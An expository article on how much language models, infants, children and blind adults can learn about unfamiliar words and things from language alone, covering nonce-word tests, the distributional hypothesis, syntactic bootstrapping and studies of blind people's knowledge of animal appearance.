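# What language models can learn about unfamiliar things from language alone, and which words carry the information

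## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. A text-only model has learned only from text, so it has never seen a zebra or tasted spinach. It can still state that zebras are striped, and it can draw conclusions about things whose names are new to it. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists study how much people and machines can learn about an unfamiliar thing from language alone, and which parts of the language provide the information.

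Suppose a speaker says, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." "Wug" and "dax" are invented words, yet a listener can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although" marks concession, a relation in which one clause raises an expectation and the other denies it. Someone who hates leafy vegetables should rank them low, so preferring wugs to daxes goes against expectation only if wugs are leafy vegetables.

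The example comes from *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models draw such conclusions from words like "because" and "although". If the speaker says "because" instead of "although", the conclusion is that wugs are not leafy vegetables. If the speaker also says "love" instead of "hate", the conclusion is again that they are.

Linguists divide words into content words, which are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, and function words, which are grammatical words such as articles, quantifiers, prepositions and conjunctions. Here "hate", "leafy", "vegetables" and "prefer" are content words, and "although" and "to" are function words. A listener who missed either "although" or "hate" could not tell whether wugs are leafy vegetables, so it is hard to credit one word with the information. Researchers usually change a single word and check whether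 the conclusion changes.

### How a language model learns

Engineers train a language model by having it predict what comes next in stretches of text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that learning to put "morning" after "Good" takes little more than counting which words follow which. Other predictions require more. For example, a model will do better at finishing "the zebra's coat is black and" if its weights encode something about zebras.

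Some language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, and others learn to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Chang and Bergen (2021) trained both kinds in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. Chatbots later get a much smaller round of training on examples of the tasks their makers want them to do.

What comes out is a probability. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, define the probability of a word *w* after a context *c* as

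$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{p(cw)}{p(c)}$$

where *p*(*c*) is the total probability of all texts that begin with *c*. If a model gives texts beginning "Good" a probability of 0.002 and texts beginning "Good morning" a probability of 0.001, then "morning" has a probability of one half after "Good". Researchers often use the surprisal instead, which is −log *p*(*w* | *c*). With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3. Training lowers the model's total surprisal over the text it learns from.

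Language models do not learn language as children do. Chang and Bergen trained their models on 852 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears something like 19 million words in four years. They tracked when each model learned some 600 common words. A word's frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, but only about 1% in children. Children learned words for concrete things earlier, while concreteness made no significant difference to the models. Chang and Bergen attributed these differences to the social and sensory experience that children have and the models lack. Ficarra and colleagues tried several other measures, including how a model treats a word in places where it does not belong, but the models' order of learning did not match the children's on any of them. So when a text-only model learns something, that is good evidence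 that the text contained it, but much weaker evidence that a child learns it the same way.

### Three things "language gives knowledge" can mean

When a model outputs that zebras are striped, it is using *stored knowledge* of a familiar thing. Its training data may have contained the statement "zebras are striped" thousands of times, or the model may have inferred the fact from text about zebra crossings and patterned shirts. Either way, the knowledge is stored in its weights, and the question is how training put it there.

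The wug example calls for *in-context inference*. The sentence about wugs is in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model, and the model draws a conclusion from it without any change to its weights. The model still needs stored knowledge of what "although", "prefer" and "leafy vegetable" mean, but it cannot have stored the answer.

*Learning in the weights* happens when engineers train a model further on text about a novel entity, meaning a thing, kind, place or event that the learner has no stored knowledge of. They then test the model without showing it the text. For example, they might train a model on a hundred articles about wugs and then ask it, in a fresh prompt, whether wugs are green.

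People show the same differences. A guest can follow a dinner conversation about an unfamiliar cheese and remember nothing of it the next week. A result on stored knowledge is therefore weak evidence about in-context inference, and a model that reasons well about a wug in its prompt may retain nothing about wugs once the prompt is gone. Much of the disagreement about what models learn "from language" arises because people have different items on this list in mind.

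### The distributional hypothesis

The usual starting point for explaining why text should hold information about things is *Distributional Structure* (1954), by the linguist Zellig Harris. He defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, where an environment is the other words it occurs with, each in its position. He proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", an idea now called the distributional hypothesis.

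Harris's own example was "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". Suppose a small collection of texts gave these counts (the numbers are invented):

| Environment | oculist | eye-doctor | lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ___ examined my eyes | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| the ___ prescribed new glasses | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| the ___ read out the will | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| I paid the ___ | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The row-by-row differences add up to 3 between "oculist" and "eye-doctor" and 23 between "oculist" and "lawyer". Harris would call the first pair synonyms because their environments are almost identical except in sentences that contain both, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". He also suggested testing this by asking speakers which words could fill the gap, without asking which words mean the same.

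If "dax" replaced "oculist", a reader who kept finding daxes examining eyes and prescribing glasses would soon have a fair idea of what a dax does. But the reader would be relying on words they already understood. The counts place "dax" near "eye-doctor", which helps only someone who knows what an eye-doctor is. This is the basis of the grounding objection, that a learner with only text has no connection between any of its words and the things they stand for.

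Harris claimed less than people sometimes think. He wrote of a correlation, thought only rough measurement was possible, and denied that the structure of a language matches the structure of meaning point for point. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the "oculist" pair to him, doubted that anyone could establish even the correlation, as Harris noted in a footnote.

The idea's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. In Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, the line follows a discussion of the word "ass" in phrases like "you silly ass". Firth argued that part of the meaning of "ass" is that it habitually occurs with "silly", just as part of the meaning of "cow" is that it habitually occurs with "milk". He counted this as one level of meaning among several, and he placed every text in a situation that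 included people, objects and events. A text-only model learns from which words occur together, without access to those situations.

Firth also thought that listing the company of function words such as "and", "the" and "for" is useful only because it pushes the linguist towards a more general, grammatical account. "The" appears next to nearly every noun in English, so it lacks the characteristic neighbours that a word like "milk" has. Anything a learner gets out of "the", or another function word such as "although", has to come from what the word does to the rest of the sentence.

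### Words as labels and words as cues

Much of this research rests on two views of what a word is. In one, words are labels for categories the learner already has, from perception or from birth. Lupyan and Zettersten give "dog", "water" and "spoon" as examples of words that fit this view. They note that for abstract notions such as causality and time, researchers have often assumed the words attach to innate knowledge. The rival view, sometimes called the linguistic priority hypothesis, is that our concepts themselves draw on experience with language.

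The psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued for the alternative in 2004 and, at greater length, in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (Elman, 2009). He proposed doing away with the mental dictionary. In his view, a word is a cue that acts on the listener's state of mind, and the listener builds the meaning from this and all the other cues available. The title refers to David Rumelhart's comparison of a listener to a palaeontologist reconstructing a dinosaur from fragments. For example, an author who finishes a book has written it, a student has read it, and a goat has eaten it. No dictionary entry for "finish" lists all of these meanings, but a listener understands each one immediately.

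Elman also drew on experiments in which people saw a word and then had to name another as fast as they could. The verb "arresting" on its own sped up both "cop" and "crook". After "She arrested the", only "crook" got the benefit, and after "She was arrested by the", only "cop" did. The verb is the same in both fragments. The little words "was" and "by" and the order of the parts tell the listener which role is still open. (A related idea about children, that they use the structure of a sentence to work out what a new verb means, goes by the name of syntactic bootstrapping.)

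The sentence about wugs is informative on both the label view and the cue view. If words are labels, the listener has learned which existing category "wug" belongs to. The two views differ on where that category came from, and on words like "although", which don't label anything a person could point to. The cue view handles such words more naturally, but Elman conceded that a rich enough mental dictionary might account for the same findings, and that it was not obvious how to test between the two. He described his own small network, which learned only from sentences, as little more than a metaphor, because it lacked the knowledge of events that people get from direct experience.

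Lupyan et al. argue that a vocabulary is a stock of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered, and that a strong learner forced to predict text will come to model the world the text describes. Their best case is number words, which nearly everyone can learn but hardly anyone could invent. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues take the opposite view of human thought. They found that the brain regions that respond to sentences do not respond when people work with numbers or reason about other minds, and concluded that language serves to communicate thoughts and plays no part in forming them. Lupyan et al. reply that a skill can come to occupy its own brain region and still have shaped other skills as it developed. They say the most direct test for machines would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data.

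### Why researchers invent words

If a model reads "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale" and then agrees that mangos are fruits, it may have ignored the sentence, because it already knew about mangos. Researchers avoid this problem by using nonce words, which are invented words that name novel entities. The practice goes back to Jean Berko. In 1958 she showed children a drawing of a creature, called it a wug, and asked what two of them would be. Children who answered "wugs" could not have been repeating a word they had heard, so they must have had a rule for plurals.

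Experimenters often use two nonce words at once. Some of the words under test, such as "before", relate two things and so need two names. A second name also makes a wrong answer possible. If "wug" is the only unfamiliar name in the prompt, a model can link it to whatever else is mentioned and appear to understand. If the prompt reads "Wugfest happened before Daxday" and the question is which started first, the model has to choose between the names. Brubaker and colleagues then swap the names, so that a model biased toward "Wugfest" is right in one version and wrong in the other.

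A nonce word is not entirely new to a language model, because models break words into smaller pieces, all of which appeared in their training data. "Wug", Berko's name for an imaginary creature, has been in linguistics textbooks for decades, so most large models have probably been trained on text about it. Brubaker and colleagues considered adding new symbols to the model's vocabulary, but the model would then have needed training on them, and the test would have measured learning in the weights instead of inference from context. Swapping the names does not make them new, but it does stop old associations from raising the score.

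### What counts as a right answer

One statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. For example, "Wugs are red vegetables" entails "wugs are vegetables". An implicature is weaker because the speaker only suggests it and can take it back without contradiction. Brubaker and colleagues give the example "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York." A listener will gather that Austin has no tall buildings, but the speaker can add that it has some, just fewer than New York.

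The difference matters for marking, because a model that declines to draw a mere implicature may be cautious and not mistaken. Brubaker and colleagues therefore chose attributes that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island or a mammal, and treat the resulting conclusions as entailments. They admit that few attributes are perfectly yes-or-no, and that an unusual context can undo the inference. If wugs were dumplings that cooks always serve on a heap of spinach, someone who hates leafy vegetables could sensibly say the sentence about wugs and daxes, even though wugs aren't vegetables. So "entailment" is a little strong, and "what nearly any listener would conclude" is closer. It is even less clear whether daxes are leafy vegetables. The researchers disagreed among themselves about this and left such questions out.

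Once the right answers are fixed, there are two common ways to score a model. The first is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". After "Is it true that wugs are leafy vegetables?" a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" a probability of 0.04. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25, so the researcher records a "Yes". This method works even on models that haven't been trained to hold a conversation, but the model can't reason in writing before it answers.

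The other way is to compare two nearly identical sentences, which linguists call a minimal pair, without asking the model a question. Given "A zebra has stripes" and "A lion has stripes", researchers can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "has stripes" after "a zebra" than after "a lion". The score covers only the shared words, so it doesn't include how rare the word "zebra" is.

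In both cases there are two options, so a model that guesses will be right about 50% of the time, which is called chance level. On a test of 100 questions, about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. A score of 55% on that test is therefore only weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing, while the same score on several thousand independent questions is strong evidence.

A model that scores at chance may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may answer "Yes" to everything, which earns 50% whenever half the right answers are "Yes". A score well below chance can reflect some grasp of the sentence, since a model that consistently treated "although" as "because" would get every question of the wug kind wrong. High scores also need checking. When the question is which of two events came first, picking the one mentioned first gives the right answer for most sentences with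 words like "before", "then" and "later", and a model could do this without having learned what any of those words mean.

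## What children learn about a word from speech alone

Children often hear about things they can't see. Northwestern University's *By 15 months, infants begin to learn new words for objects* gives the example of a baby playing with blocks while the parents discuss kumquats along with apples and bananas. The baby can't see a kumquat, but might still gather that it is something like an apple.

### A name for something out of sight

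Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects*, tested whether babies can learn words for unseen objects. They showed videos to 67 infants aged 15 months and 67 aged 12 months. The infants watched at home, and a webcam recorded where they looked.

In each video, an actress named three familiar things, such as an apple, an orange and a banana, pointing to each as it appeared behind her. She then turned to a fourth thing, which her body hid from the infant, and said "Look, a modi!" Next, the infant saw pictures of two things that few infants of that age could name, such as a dragon fruit and an ottoman, and a voice asked the infant to find the modi. The infants had never seen a modi, so their only reason to pick the dragon fruit was that the actress had been naming fruit.

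The 15-month-olds spent 68% of their looking time on the dragon fruit, or on the matching picture in the sets about clothing, vehicles and animals. An infant with no preference would score 50%. To check whether seeing fruit had simply made the infants think of more fruit, the researchers showed a comparison group the same videos but used a different invented word at the test. That group looked at the dragon fruit about 56% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. Another group first saw three unrelated things, such as a hat, a truck and a horse, and then showed no preference. The 15-month-olds seem to have linked the word "modi" itself to something about fruit.

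This is decent evidence, but it has some weak points. Each group had only 21 to 23 infants. After registering their plan, Luchkina and Waxman also changed which seconds of looking they counted. The effect is smaller, though still significant, under the original plan. They concede that an unexpected new word may have confused the comparison group. They also don't know how much the infants had learned. An infant might have imagined a hidden fruit and taken the word as its name, or might have linked the word to fruit in general.

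The 12-month-olds did not succeed. Waxman suggested in the university's account that they may not know enough of the familiar words, which only about 30% of children that age understand. But she and Luchkina had tried to fix this by having parents read the infants a picture book of the words every day for a week. Afterwards, the infants reliably recognised nine of the twelve words that the actress used, yet they did no better at finding the modi. The infants who knew the words best did no better than the rest. The paper offers two other explanations: that imagining an unseen object while learning a word is too much work at 12 months, or that the ability only emerges later. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Out of sight but not out of mind* (2025), Luchkina mentioned attention, memory and the lack of a mental image as possible causes.

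The test may also have worked poorly for younger babies. The 12-month-olds preferred the "right" picture in all three groups, including the groups for which there was no right answer, perhaps because they like looking at animals and fruit. This preference could hide a small effect of the word, so their failure is only weak evidence that 12-month-olds lack the ability.

The infants also saw pictures of the familiar fruit, and the actress pointed and looked toward the hidden thing, so they did not learn from speech alone. Luchkina and Waxman describe an earlier experiment by Brock Ferguson, Eileen Graf and Waxman that relied more on the sentence. Infants heard "The dax is crying" with no dax in view, and then saw an animate thing and an inanimate one. The 19-month-olds looked to the animate one, but the 15-month-olds did not, possibly because children that age understand only three or four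 verbs, and this inference depends on knowing "crying".

### Sentence structure as a cue to verbs

In "The dax is crying", a child can use the familiar verb to learn about the unfamiliar noun. But the child also has to learn the verbs. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings* (1990), the psychologist Lila Gleitman argued that watching the world is not enough to learn them, because most scenes fit several verbs. When a fox chases a rabbit, for example, the rabbit also flees from the fox. A child also can't see what verbs like "think" describe. Gleitman traced the common-sense view, that a child learns "run" by hearing it when somebody is running, back to the philosopher John Locke.

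Gleitman and Barbara Landau had tested the common-sense view, that children learn a word from the situations in which they hear it, on a mother's speech to her blind child. The child took "look" to mean exploring something by hand. To see whether she could have learned this from what was within her reach when her mother said the word, Landau and Gleitman went through recordings made before she used any verbs. Something was within her reach for 72% of her mother's uses of "look", 39% of "see", 97% of "put" and "give", and 100% of "hold". If the child had gone by what was in reach, she should have picked "hold" or "put" as the word for exploring by hand.

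Sentences separate these verbs much better. "Put" occurs with three noun phrases, as in "John put the ball on the table", because putting involves a person, a thing and a place. "See" can take a whole clause, as in "Let's see if there's cheese in the refrigerator", because people can perceive events as well as things. Nobody says "Let's put if there's cheese in the refrigerator." According to the syntactic bootstrapping hypothesis, children use such patterns. If a new verb takes a clause, it probably has to do with perceiving, thinking or talking.

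The rival hypothesis, semantic bootstrapping, comes from the linguist Jane Grimshaw and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They propose that a child first learns a verb's meaning by watching, then uses that meaning to predict which sentences the verb can appear in. Children do make such predictions. One child said "Don't eat the baby" to stop her mother feeding it, apparently reasoning that "eat the baby" should mean "make the baby eat", just as "sank the ship" means "made the ship sink". Gleitman thought children very likely use both kinds of bootstrapping.

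Letitia Naigles, who worked with Gleitman, ran what Gleitman called the first direct demonstration of syntactic bootstrapping. Two-year-olds watched a person in a rabbit costume repeatedly push a person in a duck costume into a squat while both wheeled their free arms. Some children heard "The rabbit is gorping the duck" and others heard "The rabbit and the duck are gorping." Then the two actions appeared on separate screens, and a voice asked the children to find gorping. Nearly all the children who heard the first sentence looked longer at the pushing, and nearly all who heard the second looked longer at the arm-wheeling.

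Gleitman pointed to a related experiment in which children could not rely on whether a noun came before or after the verb, as they could have with "duck". It used sentences such as "Big Bird is flexing Cookie Monster" and "Big Bird is flexing with Cookie Monster", which have the names in the same order. Children aged 27 months looked at the scene in which one character moved the other only when they heard the sentence without "with", so the preposition changed what they took the verb to mean.

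In Naigles's experiment, the sentence only helped the children choose between two actions they could see. A child couldn't tell from "The rabbit is gorping the duck" that gorping involves squatting. Gleitman compared the sentence to a zoom lens and said that the children got the rest of the meaning from the scene. She also thought that children would never learn the difference between "break", "tear", "shatter" and "crumble" from sentence patterns.

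In *"Really? She Blicked the Baby?"* (2009), Sylvia Yuan and Cynthia Fisher had two-year-olds watch two people use the made-up verb "blick" in conversation, without showing them any action it might describe. Some children heard sentences like "Jane blicked the baby!" and others heard sentences like "Jane blicked!" Later the children saw two events side by side, one with two participants and one with a single participant, and heard "Find blicking!" Those who had heard about Jane and the baby looked longer at the event with two participants. They did so even when the test took place on another day. This is the strongest of these experiments on what language alone provides, because the children had stored something about a verb's meaning that they could only have got from sentences. They had learned only a little, though, roughly that blicking is something one person does to another.

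Younger children may only be counting nouns. In *Counting the Nouns*, Yuan, Fisher and Snedeker proposed that children start out expecting one noun for each participant in an event, and found support for this in 136 children aged 19 and 21 months. A sentence with two nouns would then suggest an event with two participants, even to a child who knows very little grammar.

*Quantifying the syntactic bootstrapping effect in verb learning* (Cao and Lewis, 2021) pooled 60 experiments with 849 participants and found that the effect was reliable. The experiments averaged about 14 participants each, so the pooled result is more trustworthy than any single experiment.

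### "A zav" and "Zav"

Small words and word endings can also change what a child takes a new word to mean. In a 1957 experiment that Gleitman describes, the psychologist Roger Brown showed children aged three to five a picture of something like spaghetti being poured into a container. Children asked to show him "some blick" pointed to the spaghetti, those asked for "a blick" pointed to the container, and those asked for "blicking" pointed to the pouring. The picture and the invented word were the same, so the difference came from "some", "a" and "-ing".

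In 1974, Nancy Katz, Erica Baker and John Macnamara showed young children a doll and called it either "a zav" or "Zav", so that only the article differed. Children who heard "a zav" took the word to apply to other dolls of the same sort, and children who heard "Zav" took it as that doll's own name. Gleitman reports that children as young as 18 months did this. When the researchers named toy blocks instead, the article made no such difference, presumably because people rarely give a block its own name. The children were combining the article with what they already knew about dolls and blocks.

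By the age of two, children also use a word's place in the sentence to decide whether it names a thing or an action. *How Early is Infants' Attention to Objects and Actions Shaped by Culture?* describes experiments in which 24-month-olds saw a girl petting a toy dog. Some heard "The girl is petting the blick" and others heard "The girl is blicking the dog." Whether they later chose the girl petting a pillow or the girl kissing the dog depended on which sentence they had heard.

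Infants can learn new function words. Monica Barbir and colleagues exposed French 20-month-olds to two invented articles, "ko" for animate things and "ka" for inanimate ones. The infants could then use the articles to guess whether a new noun named something animate or inanimate. Laver, Yun and colleagues, in *Distributional learning over meaningful words facilitates semantic inferences about previously unknown words*, point out that these infants already knew French articles and may have applied that knowledge to the new ones.

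In all these experiments, children learn from the function word what kind of meaning to look for (a substance, an object, an action, an individual or an animate thing), but not which substance or which object. The children in Brown's experiment learned from the picture what blick looks like.

### The sentences around a word

Sometimes the useful information about a word is in another sentence. Horowitz and Frank (2013), in *Young children’s developing sensitivity to discourse continuity as a cue to reference*, give the example of a child who hears "I love chinchillas!" The child learns very little from that sentence alone, but learns more if the speaker has just said "I got a new pet" and then adds "They're so soft." This helps because people tend to stay on a topic for several sentences. In recordings of parents with babies of 6 to 18 months, Frank and other colleagues had found that this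 continuity was as good a guide to what a parent was talking about as pointing or gaze.

Horowitz and Frank tested whether children use the surrounding sentences to work out which object a new word names. They put two unfamiliar toys in front of 128 children aged two to five and described each toy in two sentences. For half the children, the experimenter asked "Have you seen a toma before?" between the two sentences about one toy. She looked at the child, not at either toy, while she asked. Children aged three and over reliably chose the toy she was in the middle of describing as the toma, and the older ones did so more consistently. Two-year-olds tended to choose it too, but not reliably. Adults almost always chose it.

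To test the simpler explanation that children chose whichever toy had been mentioned most recently, the experimenter asked the other half of the children the question after both sentences about a toy. If they were following recency, they should have chosen the second toy, but neither children of any age nor adults did so reliably. However, the results in all four age groups lean slightly toward recency, and with 16 children in each group, the study could have missed a modest tendency.

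Sullivan and Barner (2015), in *Discourse bootstrapping*, reported two experiments on how children aged two to four use the surrounding talk to learn words when it is unclear what a new word refers to. A follow-up by Sullivan, Boucher and colleagues, *Explanation-based discourse inferences support early word learning*, tested 96 preschoolers, about four years old on average, on cases in which one sentence explains another. In an invented example, a child hears "The dog is shivering. He lost his wug." If the child infers that the dog is shivering because he lost his wug, though the speaker never said "because", the child can conclude that a wug keeps a dog warm.

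Adults often tell children how a new word relates to a familiar one, so the children don't have to work it out. Clark (1999) found in *Acquisition in the Course of Conversation* that parents use phrases such as "is a kind of", "is a part of" and "looks like", and that children aged two and younger make use of them. A child who learns that a kumquat is a kind of fruit can then expect it to have the properties they believe fruit has.

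### Why known words matter

All these children already knew some of the words around the new one. To study how people learn without that knowledge, researchers teach adults invented languages. Long Ouyang, Lera Boroditsky and Michael Frank (2017) taught English speakers an artificial language. The learners were better at picking up the grammar, and at inferring what the invented words meant, when some of the words were ordinary English ones. But the language had only 18 possible sentences, and as Laver and colleagues note, a learner could have got the meaning of an invented word from the English word next to it, without learning anything about the wider pattern.

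Laver and colleagues made a larger language entirely from invented words. Each sentence had one to three noun-like words followed by a verb-like word. One group of noun-like words appeared mostly in positions where languages tend to put people and animals, and the other mostly where they tend to put objects. Nobody told the participants any of this. Before the 300 sentences, half the participants learned the meanings of nine of the words, for example that "modi" means "doctor". The other half heard the same nine words without meanings.

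Afterwards, all the participants saw twelve other words from the language and chose each one's meaning from three pictures: a person or animal, an object, and an action. Those who had learned nine meanings chose correctly 50% of the time on their first attempt, compared with 33% for guessing. Those who had only heard the nine words did no better than chance, though they had seen the same sentences. Further comparison groups had to learn meanings that didn't fit the sentence patterns, and they were at chance on the first attempt whether or not they had learned the nine meanings.

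The nine words might have helped in two ways. Someone who knows that "modi" means "doctor" might guess the meaning of a sentence about a modi, and so learn something about its other words. Or they might notice that "modi" appears in the same positions as "regli", and conclude that a regli is probably also a person or an animal. Laver and colleagues separated these two explanations in another experiment, in which half of the test words never shared a sentence with a word whose meaning the participants had learned. They concluded that the benefit came mainly from noticing that words appeared in the same positions.

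Harris's word counts have the same limit. The untaught participants had enough information to sort the words into groups, but nothing to tell them which group was the animals. The experiment was modest, with only 300 sentences and a choice among three broad kinds of meaning, but it is relevant to language models. A text-only model is like the untaught participants for its whole vocabulary. But when "wug" appears in its prompt, the model has already learned from a great deal of text how the surrounding words are used.

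### What children have besides the words

Children can look at and handle objects, but this does not settle what a word means, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out. Someone who points at a rabbit and says "rabbit" might mean the leg or the fur. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children seem to expect a new word to name a whole object, which rules out many such guesses.

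Children also learn from other people, and they keep track of what those people know. *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues* describes an experiment by Nameera Akhtar, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello in which 24-month-olds played with four nameless objects. An adult played with them for three of the objects but was away for the fourth. The adult later looked toward all four and exclaimed "There's a modi!" When asked to get the modi, the children picked the object that was new to the adult. The sentence itself gave them no reason to choose that object, so they had to remember what the adult had seen and understand that people get excited about new things.

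Speakers also change pitch, pause and lengthen syllables at the edges of phrases, cues that writing mostly leaves out. Infants are sensitive to all three, and Gleitman considered this important because a child has to find the phrases in a sentence before using them to learn verbs. In experiments by James Morgan and Elissa Newport, adults learned the grammar of an artificial language when they had cues to which words belonged together, but not when they had only the words. A text-only model has to find the phrases from punctuation and the words alone.

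*Parent‐Reported Relations Between Vocabulary and Motor Development in Infancy* describes a neural network that Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained on video and sound recorded from one child's point of view between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match several words to the objects they name. It had no body and could not share attention with anyone, so seeing things while hearing their names appears to be enough to learn some common nouns.

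## Knowing how things look without seeing them: blind adults and text-trained models

People blind from birth are the closest human case to a learner that uses language to find out how things look. The comparison is imperfect because a blind person can stroke a cat, hear a crow and ask questions, and a text-only model can't. But no sense except sight detects colour, and few people have touched a giraffe, so most of what a blind adult knows about such things comes from other people's talk.

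John Locke doubted that blind people could learn much about colour from talk. He argued that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact while believing that "yellow" was a word for how a marigold feels. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested this kind of claim in *Language and Experience* (1985), their book about blind children. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, recount that one of the children, a four-year-old called Kelli, knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She also knew that colour belongs to physical things and that only the eyes can perceive it. Somebody could easily have told Kelli that milk is white, but it is less likely that anybody explained to her that ideas have no colour, so she may have worked that out herself.

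### Sorting animals by shape, skin and colour

Kim and colleagues studied how much blind adults know about appearance and how they learn it. They chose animals, which have a stable size, shape, skin and colour and are mostly known by sight. They tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and collected answers online from more sighted people for comparison. Participants worked with animal names on cards, in Braille or in print.

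When participants ordered animals by size and by height, the average orderings of the two groups were nearly identical. Individual blind participants' size rankings, however, agreed with the online ranking only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked giraffes and elephants as taller than lions and kangaroos, but only the sighted group consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants.

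In another task, blind and sighted participants sorted 30 animals into piles three times, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's shares with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 would mean no relation.

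| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

When sorting by colour, the sighted participants made a white pile (polar bear, sheep, swan), a pink pile (pig, flamingo) and so on. The blind participants' piles showed no such groups, and the researchers could tell every blind participant's colour sorting from a sighted person's.

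### Learning from description or from category

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour and most about shape, even though colour was by far the easiest for sighted people to describe. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description by asking the sighted participants to label their piles. The score, in the last column of the table, is higher when people need few words and choose the same ones. Colour got labels like "black and white", while the labels for shape were long and vague ("four legs", "large"). If blind people learned how things look by remembering what sighted people tell them, such as "elephants are grey", they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour.

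Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that ostriches are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that ostriches have them too. Category predicts shape and skin well but colour poorly, since animals as different as polar bears, sheep and swans are all white.

Blind people seem to infer how an animal looks from its category, and their mistakes are better evidence of this than their agreements with sighted people. Asked what covers various animals, 30% of the blind participants said elephants had fur, and 50% said hippos did, which is what a person would guess from knowing only that they are land mammals. Over half said that sharks have scales, like other fish, while most sighted participants said skin. (Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.) Asked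 whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted participants picked the parrot, while most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, we would expect gaps in their knowledge, but not so many errors that fit the animal's category.

Another explanation for the trouble with colour goes back to Locke. A blind person can attach "round" to the experience of touching round things, but has no experience to attach "white" to. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out, but they point out that blind adults know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and can tell a flash from a glow. Work reviewed in *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) suggests that blind people know colour facts without relying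 on them much. When people judged how similar foods and vegetables were, colour affected the judgments of sighted participants but not those of blind ones. Kim and colleagues report the same of blind people who could correctly say that bananas are yellow.

*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain-imaging evidence that blind and sighted people both have a system of colour knowledge derived from language, and that only sighted people have a second system derived from the senses.

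### The dispute over word statistics

A few months later, in a letter to the same journal titled *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that Kim and colleagues had set language aside too quickly. They used an older and simpler relative of language models, which learns a list of numbers (a vector) for each word by predicting the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, much as in Harris's counts for "oculist" and "eye-doctor". They measured how close the vector for "shark" was to those for "skin", "scales", "fur" and "feathers", and how close the animals' vectors were to one another.

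The vectors partly reproduced blind and sighted people's judgments about shape, skin and colour, although the program had no mechanism for drawing inferences. They did worst on colour. Vectors also did fairly well on words for light such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". Blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar these words are correlate at 0.90, and the vectors correlate at 0.63 with the blind group and 0.59 with the sighted group. Lewis and colleagues added that anyone who infers feathers from "bird" must first learn which animals are birds, and they found that information in the word statistics too.

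Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that they had never meant to reject language as a source. They wanted to know how people learn appearance from language. For example, someone told that "florbs" (an invented word) are a type of bird can infer that florbs have feathers and wings. Inferring that members of a category have its properties is called property inheritance, and researchers also test models on it directly. Kim and colleagues doubted that blind people learn that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur".

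Kim and colleagues' best argument was that the vectors make different errors from blind people. On every dimension, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the vectors. The vectors matched people on shape but not on skin texture, which blind people know well, and they wrongly assigned feathers to goldfish, a mistake no participant made. So simple word statistics are not enough to explain what blind people know. This is weaker evidence about more powerful learners, and Kim and colleagues suggested that models would learn appearance better from text if they, like people, made inferences across categories.

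### Reporting bias

Another letter disputed the inference that because colour is easy to describe, people must hear about it often. People seldom mention that a ball is round or an elephant is grey, because everyone knows it, but they do mention it when an elephant is white. This tendency, called reporting bias, makes how often people say something a poor guide to how often it is true.

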